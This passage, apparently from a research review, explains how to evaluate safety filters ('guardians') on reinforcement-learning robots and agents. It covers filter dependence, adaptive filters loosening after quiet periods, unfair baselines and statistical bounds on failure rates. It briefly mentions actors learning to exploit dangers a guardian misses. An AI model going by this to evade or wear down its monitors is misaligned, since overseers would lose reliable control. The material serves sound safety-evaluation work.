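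Success rates alone can be just as misleading. Without a guardian, the arm succeeded in 90% of attempts and hit something in 94%. In the grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward while it kept falling into the lava. Counting only the attempts that succeed without a collision avoids both problems. By that measure, the arm scored 123 out of 150 with Chen and Nan's guardrail and 9 without it.

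### A good record belongs to the pair

An actor with a guardian may have an excellent record because it is safe, or because the guardian keeps correcting it. The record looks the same until someone removes or replaces the guardian. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in simulation and tested them with and without their safety filters. These are the results for one learning algorithm and one type of filter, averaged over ten agents with 100 tests each:

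| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balance a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Dock a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Dock a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Dock a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Dock a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

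The agents that docked in two dimensions had become dependent on the filter. A penalty for triggering it reduced the dependence but also lowered their success rate with the filter from 92% to 73%. In three dimensions, the penalty reduced dependence and raised the success rate with the filter. Some agents became dependent while others with identical settings didn't, so the result of testing a single agent could depend on which one was tested.

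*CBF-RL* (2025) similarly reports that robots trained with only a filter did well while it was active and much worse without it. Robots trained with both the filter and a reward for safe behaviour could reach their goal without the filter.

Dependence matters less if the guardian stays on permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the actor learns to avoid needless corrections. But the safety record then applies only to that combination, so designers have to test the pair again if they update either part. A new pairing can work well. In *FAITH*, a new actor trained with an existing filter performed about as well as the original pair in both test environments, but it used the same learning algorithm as the original actor and had the chance to adapt to the filter first.

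The guardian's settings can also depend too much on the combined safety record of the agent and guardian. ADVICE, by Bethell and colleagues, compares each proposed action with similar ones from its data and allows it if enough of them were safe. When recent violations fall well below their longer-term average, it requires fewer safe examples. But violations may be rare only because the guardian was strict. ADVICE becomes stricter again when violations rise, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot would have to have accidents before the guardian became stricter.

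### What a study should report

No single number reveals all of these failures. A study of a guardian should report at least the following:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations and task success, with the guardian on and off | Same actor and starting positions; also count runs that succeed without a violation | Standing still, and dependence on the guardian |
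| Intervention rate | Share of actions blocked or changed, over the whole of training and use | Constant braking, or a sudden drop that needs explaining |
| Misses and false alarms | Check a random sample of allowed and blocked actions from the current actor | Uncorrected false alarms, and dangers the actor has learned to exploit |
| Fallback success | Restart the fallback from recorded hand-overs and count how often it prevents the failure | Late alarms and weak fallbacks |
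| Results under changed conditions | New obstacles, surfaces, sensor errors or patients, without retraining | Confidence in unfamiliar situations |

Some of these tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot or patient. Researchers can instead run the tests with the guardian off in a simulator, but the results will be only as accurate as the simulator. For treatment advice, reviewing a sample of warnings may be the only practical way to estimate how many are false alarms.

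The comparison with unprotected agents also has to be fair. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some had given the safe agents easier starting positions or had tuned settings only for those agents. Others had made the unprotected agents learn to carry on after crashes that should have ended the run. After they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

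Chen and Nan tested whether their guardrail still worked under changed conditions. In a simulated maze, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65% to 41%. With a wall that was absent during training, it reduced the share from 70% to 44%, about the same relative improvement. When the researchers pushed the robot towards danger for five steps, the guardrail reduced the share only from 78% to 66%. It could not act during the push, so some of those collisions were unavoidable.

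Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty, which a study should state. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

In another of Chen and Nan's tests, a simulated arm had no collisions in 100 episodes with the guardrail, compared with 70 collisions without it. The guardrail clearly helped, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. The sample size for the guardrail's miss rate includes only the dangerous actions proposed.

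The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Qin and colleagues tested a detector for faulty updates to a robot's policy on twelve deliberately damaged versions, three from each of four training runs. It missed three, all from the same run, so they count the twelve tests as four independent observations. If the detector had caught all twelve, the highest miss rate consistent with that result would have been 22% with twelve independent tests, but 53% with four.

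The rule can be misleading if researchers count every time step as a trial, as the cart test shows. With the best safety policy, three training runs produced no mistakes in 1.5 million steps, which would suggest a rate of at most two per million. Another safety policy, trained the same way with a different random seed, led to more than 25 mistakes, so the result for the best policy can't be generalized to the training method.

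To be 95% confident that a guarded robot fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. This bound applies only to the test conditions and to the actor and guardian that were tested, so researchers must start the count again if they retrain either one.
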